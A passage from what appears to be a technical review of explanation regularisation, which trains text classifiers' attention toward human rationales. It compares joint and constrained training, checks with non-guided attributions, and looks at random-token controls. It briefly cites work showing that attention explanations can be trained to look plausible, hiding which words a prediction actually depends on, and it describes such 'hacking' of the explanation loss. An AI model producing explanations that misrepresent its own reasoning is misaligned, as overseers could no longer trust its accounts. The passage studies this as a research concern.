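The non-guided techniques ALTI and DecompX can both detect a large change, as shown by networks that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, without labels. When the loss acted on rollout, the AUC rose to 0.882 for ALTI and 0.833 for DecompX. When it acted on last-layer attention, the AUC reached 0.890 for attention but fell to 0.530 for DecompX, below its score for ordinary classifiers. Even without a competing classification task, the network could satisfy the loss almost completely without relying more on the rationale tokens, as measured by DecompX.

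Guiding a global technique had a different problem, because the guided attribution itself hardly improved. Rollout's score rose only from 0.279 to 0.287, whereas training on the explanation loss alone brought it to 0.894. After joint training, the explanation loss for rollout was 0.064, twice the 0.032 the network could reach. Improving a global attribution means changing many layers, which tends to worsen classification, and the researchers chose their settings by classification loss. Joint training therefore left the explanation loss high, which constrained training is meant to prevent.

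With rollout, average F1 on Movies rose by 1.7 points even though no attribution became noticeably more plausible. If that gain is real, greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to be the cause, which casts doubt on the usual explanation of why ER works.

The evidence comes from one model, one task and SST's algorithmic rationales. It is weakest for Movies, where F1 rose most. Movies had no ALTI or DecompX results, so the only non-guided methods for checking attention guidance were rollout, which fell from 0.496 to 0.491, and input times gradient, which stayed at 0.581. The researchers also did not replace words and measure the effect on the prediction, which would have tested reliance more directly.

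### How the loss can fall while reliance stays the same

A network with two layers is enough to show how this can happen. Take "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted" again, and suppose for simplicity that the annotator marked only "acted". In the lower layer, the position of "acted" takes 80% of its content from "thin" and 20% from itself. In the top layer, the classification token attends only to "acted". Ignoring residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the weights are:

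| | thin | acted | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both layers together | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 |

Top-layer attention matches the rationale perfectly, so its explanation loss is zero and its AUC is 1. To see what the prediction depends on, let "thin" enter the network as −1 and "acted" as +1. The classification token then receives

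$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (+1) = -0.6$$

Replacing "thin" with a word that enters as +1 changes this from −0.6 to +1, a difference of 1.6. Replacing "acted" with a word that enters as −1 changes it from −0.6 to −1, a difference of 0.4. The unmarked word, "thin", therefore has four times as much influence as the marked word, "acted".

If the loss acted on both layers together, it would be 1.6/7 = 0.229, and training could reduce it by changing the lower layer. Residual connections would weaken the effect but not remove it. With rollout's even split, 40% of the content at the position of "acted" would still come from "thin".

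Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. The example proves only that this is possible, but it fits the finding that attention guidance changed the top layer and did not change the DecompX attributions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention explains predictions before they applied these tests to ER. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, with one layer of attention on top. On SST, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.39 in the BiLSTM, and 0.69 in a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them. The two-layer example would suggest this difference, since attention to a position is more informative about the word there if the position doesn't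 also carry information from other words.

Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original attention weights seemed to show that the word "waste" was responsible for the prediction. They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive label at 0.01. In their view, two such different sets of weights can't both explain the prediction.

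Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. Even if other weights are possible, the actual ones can still be an explanation, though perhaps not the only one.

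To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. Its F1 score on IMDb was 0.905 with ordinary attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the networks trained to have different attention. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter.

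This defence applies to attention learned only for classification. ER adds a second loss on the attention weights, so training can make them differ from what the classifier uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that an extra loss can reduce attention to chosen words while the predictions still depend on them. ER has a different purpose, but it also trains the attention weights directly.

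The test with the simple classifier can't show whether classifiers trained with ER rely more on the rationale tokens, either. Weights that match human rationales would probably do well on this test whatever the original network relied on, because they would point the simple classifier to words like "wonderfully".

Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggests that guiding attention may have little effect on SST. When they fixed all the attention weights of a BiLSTM at equal values, its F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. The result may not carry over to BERT, which uses attention in every layer, but it is a reason not to assume that the weights in one layer determine the prediction.

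### Supervised attention for hate speech

Two later studies of hate speech appear to contradict Ferreira and colleagues. The first, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, proposes Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) and reports explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful. SRA guides one attention head in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers and uses that head's attention as the explanation. The table compares SRA on HateXplain with attention from two earlier classifiers. Lower sufficiency is better.

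| Classifier | AUPRC | IOU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with earlier attention guidance | 0.626 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| SRA | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Whether SRA improves plausibility depends on the metric. Its IOU-F1 is about four times that of BERT without rationales, but its AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off for selecting words, is slightly lower. On faithfulness, SRA has better sufficiency but slightly worse comprehensiveness.

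Both faithfulness scores depend on the attribution as well as the classifier, because each one deletes or keeps the words that the attribution selected. If two classifiers rely equally on an insult but only one attribution highlights it, that attribution will get better scores. A fairer comparison would delete the same words, those that annotators marked, from both classifiers' inputs and measure which classifier's prediction changes more.

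The earlier classifiers also come from other papers, so their training may differ in more than the rationales. The SRA experiments did include a proper control, the same model with the weight of the explanation loss set to zero. Its IOU-F1 was 0.019, compared with 0.537 at the chosen weight, so this head was a very poor explanation without guidance. But the control's results cover only classification, plausibility and fairness. They omit comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two scores on which the claim of greater faithfulness depends.

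The choice of head made almost no difference. Guiding any of the twelve heads in that layer gave an IOU-F1 between 0.528 and 0.551, and guiding the average attention of any layer in the upper half gave between 0.523 and 0.541. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* presents this as robustness. The scores would also be this similar if a head were easy to redirect without much effect on the rest of the network. BERT has 144 heads, and the three layers above the guided one can still collect information from every position.

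One published example suggests an effect on predictions. In a hateful post that compares refugees to rabid foxes, SRA directed attention to the words that annotators had marked. The probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, although "offensive" remained more likely at 60%. One post is not enough to distinguish the effect of the rationales from ordinary variation between training runs.

In Portuguese, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for SRA, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP in an earlier study of the same base model, BERTimbau. Deleting the words that SRA highlights therefore leaves much of the classifier's confidence intact, which suggests that other words matter too. Applying LIME or SHAP to the SRA classifier would have tested this directly, but the SRA study includes no non-guided attributions for that classifier and no random-token control.

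### Gains under two non-guided techniques

The second apparent exception is closer to the test Ferreira and colleagues proposed. Talukdar and colleagues (October 2026) used multitask learning, adding a small layer to RoBERTa that predicts the marked words from the tokens' final vectors, so integrated gradients and SHAP are both non-guided. Compared with ordinary RoBERTa, the full method raised AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.59 with integrated gradients and from 0.48 to 0.52 with SHAP.

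However, the two classifiers differed in more than the rationale loss. The full method also includes an adversary that predicts which group a post targets, while training changes the encoder to make that prediction harder. The researchers trained the full method for 20 passes through the data and ordinary RoBERTa for 10. All results come from one random seed, and the researchers computed SHAP for only 1,000 posts.

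They also tested the components separately, with the following AUPRC scores.

| Training | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Labels and rationales | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Labels and adversary | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.59 | 0.52 |

By these figures, the rationales alone raise AUPRC by 0.03 under both techniques, which is better evidence than the comparison with the full method. But plausibility can also rise without rationales. The adversary alone adds 0.02 under SHAP, and switching from BERT to RoBERTa added 0.04 with integrated gradients, more than the rationales did.

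Even the gain of 0.03 is weak evidence, because it comes from a single seed and the same paper reports different results for nominally identical settings. In a second set of results, Talukdar and colleagues vary the weight of the adversary, and a weight of zero should reproduce the version with labels and rationales. At that weight, however, AUPRC is 0.55 with integrated gradients and 0.48 with SHAP, almost the same as with labels only. Accuracy for this setting is 75.6% in one set of results and 78.4% in the other, and ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy is also reported as both 69.2% and 74.8%.

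Talukdar and colleagues warn against treating plausibility as faithfulness. They did not repeat the training with randomly chosen tokens, so even a reliable gain under both techniques would not show whether the human choice of words had produced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues did train with random tokens, and they also checked their results with SHAP, which was not used to guide the training.

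## What happens when a classifier is forced to rely on the rationale tokens?

Joint training hardly changed how much the classifiers relied on the rationale tokens, so it can't show whether relying on them improves robustness. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also tried constrained training, which forces the explanation loss down.

### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained training looks for the lowest classification loss among classifiers whose explanation loss is no higher than a bound $b$:

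$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

To find a bound the network could reach, the researchers first trained it on the explanation loss alone, with three seeds for each guided technique. The bound for held-out data was the average of the lowest losses on held-out excerpts. The bound for training data was about 1.5 times the average of the lowest training losses. For rollout, the two bounds were 0.031 and 0.030, whereas joint training had only reduced the loss to 0.064.

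A Lagrange multiplier then enforces the bound. It takes the place of the fixed weight $\lambda$, but it changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} - b), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} - b)\big)$$

Training updates the network's parameters to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ and updates $\lambda$ in steps whose size depends on $\eta$. When the explanation loss exceeds its bound, for example 0.064 against 0.030, $\lambda$ rises and the explanation loss counts for more in the next step. Once the loss is below the bound, $\lambda$ falls and training can give more weight to the labels. Ferreira and colleagues updated $\lambda$ with RMSprop, which rescales each step by the size of recent ones, so $\lambda$ can grow quickly even when the violation is small.

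From each run they kept the version of the network with the lowest classification loss on held-out excerpts, provided its explanation loss on those excerpts was below 1.1 times the bound. None of the joint runs met the bound.

### Raising the weight instead

A large fixed $\lambda$ also pushes the explanation loss down, but it may miss the best classifier that meets a given bound. Suppose training could produce only three classifiers:

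| Classifier | Classification loss | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.02 |

With a bound of 0.04, the best choice is B. With a fixed weight, A has the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below 3.5 and C does when it is above 3.5, so no value of $\lambda$ makes B the best choice.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this can't happen when both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the weight is right, but the losses of deep networks are not convex. They also point out that a weight is hard to choose because it doesn't say what level the constrained quantity will reach. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights landed on that target, while an adaptive multiplier did so with 15 of 20 step sizes. It reached 84% accuracy, compared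 with 74% for the closest fixed weight. (They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.)

Ferreira and colleagues also ran joint training with fixed weights $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, with five runs for each. A large enough $\lambda$ brought the explanation loss close to the lowest value the network could reach. Small weights had an effect with last-layer attention, but rollout needed much larger ones. For every technique, the classification loss on held-out SST excerpts rose as the explanation loss fell, and it rose less for attention than for rollout.

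If rationales helped the network learn the task, the two losses should fall together over at least part of this range. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that there is no synergy between them. However, the classification loss can rise because the classifier becomes less confident, without making more mistakes. The sweep also covers only losses on SST, so it does not show whether some intermediate weight gives the best OOD accuracy.

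### Attributions under the constraint

The next table gives the plausibility of each attribution on held-out SST excerpts after constrained training, measured by AUC.

| Guided technique | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 0.568 | 0.576 |
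| Rollout | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.769 |
| Input times gradient | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.648 | 0.613 |

Guiding rollout now raises the plausibility of every technique. DecompX is the most informative check because it is less similar to rollout than ALTI is. Its AUC rises from 0.575 to 0.813. In the layer-by-layer comparison, plausibility improves throughout the network. This is good evidence that the classifier relies more on the marked words. Guiding input times gradient has a similar but smaller effect.

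Guiding attention still fails, even though attention itself reaches 0.876. ALTI rises, as it did after joint training, but both versions of DecompX fall slightly. A tighter limit on the explanation loss therefore doesn't help if the guided technique uses only one layer.

Guiding rollout has a much weaker effect on other data. On Yelp-50, the AUC of DecompX rises from 0.603 to 0.679, about a third of the gain on SST. On Movies, rollout itself rises from 0.496 to 0.628, but the two non-guided techniques available there hardly change, with attention going from 0.700 to 0.711 and input times gradient from 0.581 to 0.593. A tighter bound would probably not help, since networks trained on the rollout loss alone did no better on either dataset. Ramirez and colleagues mention that constrained training has this limit in general, since a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate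 it on new data.

### Accuracy under the constraint

Here are the macro F1 scores in per cent, averaged over 15 runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The test sets are in order of average length in tokens.

| Test set | Length | No rationales | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (ID) | 25 | 94.36 (0.48) | 94.45 (0.49) | 91.11 (0.77) | 91.59 (1.46) |
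| Amazon | 107 | 83.89 (0.89) | 83.38 (1.11) | 81.44 (0.81) | 79.95 (2.57) |
| Yelp | 168 | 94.41 (0.99) | 94.52 (1.30) | 92.40 (0.78) | 88.99 (6.17) |
| IMDb | 288 | 91.20 (1.63) | 90.65 (2.17) | 89.19 (0.85) | 83.35 (7.58) |
| Movies | 786 | 91.01 (4.38) | 90.59 (4.80) | 89.56 (2.67) | 75.80 (15.1) |

The two kinds of guidance that increased reliance on the marked words also lowered F1 on every test set. Guiding attention, which did not increase reliance as measured by DecompX, left F1 roughly unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that OOD performance gets worse when a classifier relies, or over-relies, on plausible tokens.

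For rollout, the losses on SST, Amazon, Yelp and IMDb are statistically significant, with t-statistics between 4 and 14. The loss on Movies is not significant (t = 1.1), because the ordinary classifiers vary so much there.

The result looks different if robustness means losing little accuracy when the data change. Subtracting each OOD score from the SST score gives these gaps:

| Test set | No rationales | Rollout | Input times gradient |
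|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.47 | 9.67 | 11.64 |
| Yelp | −0.05 | −1.29 | 2.60 |
| IMDb | 3.16 | 1.92 | 8.24 |
| Movies | 3.35 | 1.55 | 15.79 |

With rollout, the gap narrows on all four datasets because F1 falls more on SST than elsewhere, as one would expect if the constraint had removed some cues that work mainly on SST. A generally worse classifier would not fully explain this. If the constraint had reversed enough predictions at random to explain the loss on SST, F1 would have fallen by about 3 points on Movies and IMDb, but it fell by 1.5 and 2.0.

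The ordinary classifier is still the better choice for Yelp reviews because it is right more often. Relying on the rationale tokens narrowed the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, but this is not an advantage because OOD accuracy fell.

Length may explain the pattern better than shortcuts. With rollout, the loss falls from 3.25 points on SST, which has the shortest texts, to 2.45 on Amazon, 2.01 on both Yelp and IMDb, and 1.45 on Movies, which has the longest. A 25-token excerpt may contain only one expression of sentiment, whereas a long review contains many, so a classifier can ignore some of the context and still get the label right. With input times gradient, the order is exactly reversed, and the loss grows from 2.77 points on SST to 15.21 on Movies. Yelp fits both patterns, despite its different subject. The five datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't prove that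 length is the cause, but they give little reason to think the constraint removed shortcuts about films.

### Other reasons for the drop

The constraint may have made the network harder to train, so that it never found a good classifier that relies on the marked words. This is a serious possibility for input times gradient, where only about one seed in three reduced both losses and the researchers trained extra models to get 15 usable runs. Even among those, the standard deviation on Movies was 15.1. On Yelp-50, whose reviews average 84 tokens, the same method scored 94.5, compared with 93.7 for ordinary classifiers. The difference is less than one review out of 50, but the method shows no sign of a collapse on short reviews. The low score on Movies is therefore poor evidence about what reliance on rationales does in general.

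Training difficulty is a weaker explanation for rollout. Rollout's results vary less between runs than the ordinary classifiers' results on all the OOD datasets. Guiding attention is also a partial control, because it used the same procedure with an almost identical bound and didn't reduce performance on SST. So the multiplier alone didn't cause the damage. There may still be a network that satisfies the rollout constraint and classifies well, but that this procedure doesn't find. Ramirez and colleagues warn that training with multipliers can oscillate, and that estimates from small batches make the multiplier noisy.

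The bound may also have been too tight. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a theoretical account of this. For a classifier $h$ that has the lowest training error among those meeting a bound $\tau$ on the explanation loss, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

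$n$ is the number of labelled texts, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for estimating the explanation loss from a limited sample. The first term on the right is the error of the best classifier that meets a slightly tighter bound. The second, $R_n$, measures how easily the classifiers that meet a slightly looser bound could fit random labels. Tightening the bound lowers the second term because fewer classifiers remain, but it can raise the first, since too small a $\tau$ may exclude every good classifier.

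The theorem concerns new data from the same source, and it is too general to yield a number for a network like BigBird. But it suggests why the constraint did more harm than good on SST. With 6,920 labelled excerpts and a network pretrained on a lot of English text, the risk of fitting noise is small, so excluding classifiers brings little benefit. Ferreira and colleagues set the bound almost as low as the network could go, which makes the harm from excluding classifiers about as great as it can be.

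Forcing a classifier to rely on the rationale tokens probably makes it lose some useful context. In "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted", "but" signals that the praise outweighs the complaint. If the rationale is "wonderfully acted", the rollout target gives "but" a weight of zero, and the constraint applies to attention in every layer.

Ferreira and colleagues do not report constrained training with random tokens in place of the rationales. The drop could therefore come from relying on the words that people mark, or from restricting attention in every layer to any fixed selection of words. A random-token control would separate these two explanations. If the drop were much larger with random tokens, the words people mark would at least be preserving useful evidence.

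Like the joint results, these results come from one model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to be affected differently. That seems too confident, given that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes earlier results on learning from rationales as heterogeneous.

### A milder trade-off

Resck and colleagues also expect accuracy and plausibility to conflict, but they look for good compromises instead of pushing either to its limit. Their loss uses no attribution and compares the classifier's scores for the correct label on the rationale alone ($r$) and on two inputs made of random tokens from the same text ($n_1$ and $n_2$).

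$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\ln\frac{e^{g(r)}}{e^{g(r)} + e^{g(n_1)} + e^{g(n_2)}}$$

Suppose "wonderfully acted" gets a score of 2.0 for "positive", "plot is" gets 0.5 and "the but" gets 0.2. The loss is 0.33, and it falls if the first score rises or the others drop. Like the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues, this loss depends on the classifier's output for altered texts, so the network can't lower it just by rearranging attention in one layer.

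An algorithm then trains 30 classifiers, weighting the two losses differently each time so that the results cover the whole range of compromises. For the neural models, Resck and colleagues train only the classification layer. This makes both losses convex, so a weighted sum can reach every efficient compromise, unlike in the example with classifiers A, B and C.

The models were a logistic regression on word frequencies and two small relatives of BERT. The datasets were film reviews, positive and negative tweets, and HateXplain without its "offensive" posts. Each table cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the AUPRC of LIME attributions, both in percentage points.

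| Classifier | HateXplain | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 / +1.11 | −0.28 / +0.50 | +0.09 / +1.32 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 / +2.46 | +0.28 / +0.39 | +0.37 / +0.64 |
| Logistic regression | −9.35 / +6.96 | +0.56 / +0.85 | +0.24 / +0.40 |

In most cases, accuracy falls slightly and plausibility improves slightly. The largest improvement in plausibility comes with a loss of more than nine points of accuracy. The researchers also chose each trade-off between the two by eye from results on the test data, which makes the figures look somewhat better than they should.

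They used BERT to compare their method with guided last-layer attention on all three HateXplain labels. Guided attention had higher accuracy (67.5% against 66.5%), but their method had higher AUPRC (73.0 against 72.0), so neither is clearly better.

Their small OOD experiment suggests the opposite of what Ferreira and colleagues found. They tested the HateXplain-trained DistilBERT classifiers on HatEval, a collection of tweets focused on hate speech against specific groups. The chosen compromise gained 0.47 points on HatEval and lost 0.80 on HateXplain, while another gained 1.32 and lost 3.64. OOD accuracy generally rose with plausibility until the weight on the labels became very small. These gains are small and come from single training runs, so they may not hold up. If they do, a modest shift towards the marked words may help on new data even though a large one does harm.

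Training only the last layer limits how far the classifier can change. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts would mean updating most of its weights.

### Learning selectively from rationales

If the constraint hurts performance because it excludes useful context, one remedy is to enforce the rationales less strictly. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022) start from the observations that matching human rationales most closely doesn't necessarily give the best accuracy, and that some rationales contain too little information to predict the label. Their system is an extractor followed by a classifier, so it isn't ER in the strict sense. They tested it on reading comprehension questions (MultiRC), fact-checking and the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

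Three of their changes helped. One penalises the extractor more for missing a marked word than for adding an unmarked one, because the classifier can't use a missing word, and an extra one usually does little harm. Another selects whole sentences instead of single words. The third keeps the unselected words in the input and adds a signal to each word showing whether the extractor selected it. Accuracy on MultiRC improved by 3%. All three changes give the classifier more than the words people marked, which fits the idea that missing context is the problem.

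A fourth change was to learn only from the rationales that seemed informative enough to predict the label. It did not help and in some cases lowered accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for ER, in which the model learns which rationales to use. The evidence from *What to Learn, and How* is discouraging for this idea, although it includes no sentiment task and no OOD test of the kind that Ferreira and colleagues ran.

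Ferreira and colleagues also suggest learning which layers and heads to guide, and guiding a more accurate global technique than rollout, if someone can make one that needs little enough compute for training. Pukdee and colleagues propose a different training procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first finds a model that meets the explanation constraint and stays close to the current classifier's predictions on unlabelled texts. The second trains the classifier on the real labels and that model's predictions. On YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, with explanations derived from simple rules such as looking for the word "delicious", this method was more accurate than a fixed penalty in most settings. Pukdee and colleagues expect such constraints to help mainly when labels are scarce.

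A simpler experiment would be to loosen the bound. For rollout, Ferreira and colleagues report attributions and OOD accuracy at only two levels of explanation loss, the high one that joint training left and one close to the minimum. Training with several bounds in between, and measuring DecompX attributions and OOD accuracy at each, would show whether OOD accuracy improves at some level of reliance on the rationale tokens.

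## Do random tokens work as well as human rationales?

An explanation loss can improve accuracy on new data by making the training set harder to memorise, as many regularisers do without any human input. Ferreira and colleagues' results were an early sign of this effect, because guiding attention rollout led to fewer bad runs without making any attribution noticeably more plausible. A random-token control tests for it by keeping the loss but replacing the words people marked with randomly chosen ones. If random tokens help as much as human rationales, the gain did not come from the human choice of words.

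### How the control works

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran this comparison with BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets. The models classify sentiment in IMDb and SST, hate speech in HateXplain, and whether newspaper readers' comments in VAST are for or against a given topic. They were trained on 100, 200 or 500 texts and on the full set, with three seeds for each size.

The out-of-distribution tests for sentiment used Yelp reviews, consumer product reviews and the two rounds of DynaSent, a set of sentences that are hard to classify. The hate speech tests used comments from Reddit and YouTube, posts from a white supremacist forum, and texts that annotators wrote and then edited to reverse the label. The stance tests used two collections of tweets.

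The guided technique was last-layer attention. Besides KL divergence, absolute error, squared error and order loss, the researchers tried a loss called attention mass, which adds up the attention on unmarked tokens and divides by the length of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t:\,r_t=0} a_t$$

For "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted", with the attention weights from the earlier example, this is 0.68/7 = 0.097.

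For each text, the control draws as many tokens as people marked, using only unmarked tokens where possible. In the example it might pick "the" and "thin". This directs attention away from the rationale, so the control is not neutral. In short texts it nearly reverses the rationale. An average SST excerpt has 22 tokens, 10 of them marked, so the control takes 10 of the remaining 12.

Long texts have the opposite problem. The softmax target is so weak that the human and random targets agree on about 90% of the attention for an average IMDb review, compared with 56% for SST. Three of the five losses use this target, so on IMDb they trained the network towards almost the same attention in both conditions, which makes similar results less surprising. The other two, attention mass and order loss, depend only on which tokens are marked.

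### Accuracy with human and random tokens

The table gives BERT's macro F1, averaged over the OOD test sets for each task. The last two columns also average over the five losses. "Even attention" is another baseline. It uses no rationales and is meant to spread attention over all tokens.

| Training set | Texts | No rationales | Even attention | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
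| IMDb | 100 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| IMDb | 200 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| IMDb | 500 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| IMDb | 1,472 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SST | 100 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| SST | 200 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| SST | 500 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| SST | 6,541 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| HateXplain | 500 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| HateXplain | 14,102 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
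| VAST | 519 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

With the losses taken together, F1 scores for human rationales and random tokens never differ by more than about 0.03, even where both are far higher than with ordinary training. Individual losses vary more, and none was best throughout. With 100 IMDb reviews, squared error reached an F1 of 0.68 on Yelp with human rationales and 0.42 with random tokens, while order loss reached 0.40 with human rationales and 0.45 with random tokens.

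Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that attention guidance helps most with small training sets (such as 100 or 200 texts) and improves OOD performance on every dataset except HateXplain. That exception holds for small training sets, but with the full set, both human rationales and random tokens gave BERT a slight gain.

The large gains on small training sets come partly from weak baselines. Ordinary BERT's F1 on SST itself was 0.55 with 100 excerpts, 0.37 with 200 and 0.85 with 500. More data shouldn't make a classifier worse, so training probably failed at 200. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, separately for each method and training size. With 100 SST excerpts, this gave a rate of 0.0000001 for ordinary BERT. Training on 100 texts takes only 35 updates, which hardly change the network at that rate. Several guided versions on HateXplain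 had equally tiny rates, which may explain their poor results.

The comparison between human and random tokens is more reliable, because the paper lists one learning rate and one $\lambda$ for each loss and training size, regardless of which tokens the loss uses. But three seeds are too few to detect small differences. For SST, every standard deviation with human rationales rounds to zero, even on OOD data, so I wonder whether those runs really differed.

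DeBERTa's OOD results add little to the comparison between human rationales and random tokens. On SST and VAST, the published averages and standard deviations are identical for the two in almost every case, which is implausible for separately trained networks. On the full IMDb set, guidance lowered DeBERTa's average OOD F1 from 0.78 to 0.65 with human rationales and to 0.64 with random tokens.

### SHAP attributions

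As a non-guided check, Herrewijnen and colleagues applied SHAP to 100 test texts per dataset (21 for VAST) and measured its agreement with the rationales. These are the results for BERT trained on all of SST, again averaged over the five losses:

| Training | F1 on SST | AUC of attention | AUC of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Human rationales | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
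| Random tokens | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Human rationales made attention much more plausible and SHAP attributions slightly less plausible. This matches what Ferreira and colleagues found with DecompX, and it helps explain the accuracy results. If guiding last-layer attention leaves the classifier's reliance on each word roughly unchanged, it can't matter much which words the loss favours. The researchers suggest that the decision process changed only subtly, or that SHAP misses subtle changes.

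The IMDb results are weaker evidence. With the full training set, attention's AUC was 0.65 with human rationales and 0.64 without, so there was hardly any change for SHAP to reflect.

DeBERTa on HateXplain is an exception. With the full training set, human rationales raised the AUC of SHAP from 0.57 to 0.72, but random tokens raised it to 0.70. Greater plausibility under a non-guided technique therefore does not by itself show that a classifier learned from the rationales.

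### Slower memorisation

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that random tokens help because the explanation loss acts as noise, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts. The labels are then unrelated to the content, so a network can reduce its training loss only by memorising individual texts.

Without guidance, BERT began to overfit after about 100 updates and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided networks did not converge, and their loss curves looked much the same with human and random tokens. This supports the idea that guidance slows memorisation regardless of which words it targets.

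The shuffled-label test doesn't prove that slower memorisation caused the gains on real labels. A penalty can also slow useful learning, and the test covers only one loss per model. Learning rates may also have affected DeBERTa's result. For 500 IMDb reviews, the search chose a rate of 0.00004 for ordinary DeBERTa and 0.00002 for DeBERTa with absolute error, the loss used in its shuffled-label test. If the shuffled-label runs used these settings, the lower rate would have slowed memorisation by itself. For BERT, the corresponding rates were much closer, at 0.0001 and 0.00008.

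"Noise" is also an imprecise description, since human rationales aren't random and each text's rationale stays the same throughout training. It may be more accurate to say that both kinds of target compete with the labels.

### Even attention and reversed rationales

The even-attention baseline comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They wanted to stop hate speech classifiers from reacting to single words such as "women", without having to list those words in advance. Their loss rewards high entropy, a measure of how evenly each token spreads its attention:

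$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} - \alpha\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Here $H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In a seven-word sentence, entropy is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 if every word gets equal attention and 0 if one word gets all of it.

On template sentences that mention women, the method raised BERT's AUC for classifying them as hateful or harmless from 0.71 to 0.80. So constraining attention can reduce bias without any rationales.

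In the comparison with random tokens, training meant to spread attention evenly did no better than ordinary training. That seems to count against the idea that any constraint on attention helps. But Attanasio and colleagues applied their loss to every token in every layer, while Herrewijnen and colleagues guided only the last layer. The signs in Herrewijnen and colleagues' formula and settings are also inconsistent, so their version may not have spread attention out at all.

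*BERT, but Better* (Pieke, 2023), an earlier thesis from the same university, used a different control. It guided BERT's attention either towards the human rationale or towards every word outside it. The training set was 1,200 IMDb reviews, and the table gives average percentage accuracy over six seeds.

| Training | IMDb (ID) | Yelp | BeerAdvocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 82.8 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
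| Human rationales | 84.6 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| Reversed rationales | 86.0 | 95.1 | 63.8 |

Reversed rationales gave the best result on film reviews, but human rationales did slightly better on the two out-of-distribution datasets. With 200 reviews or fewer, both kinds of rationale clearly beat ordinary training on all three datasets.

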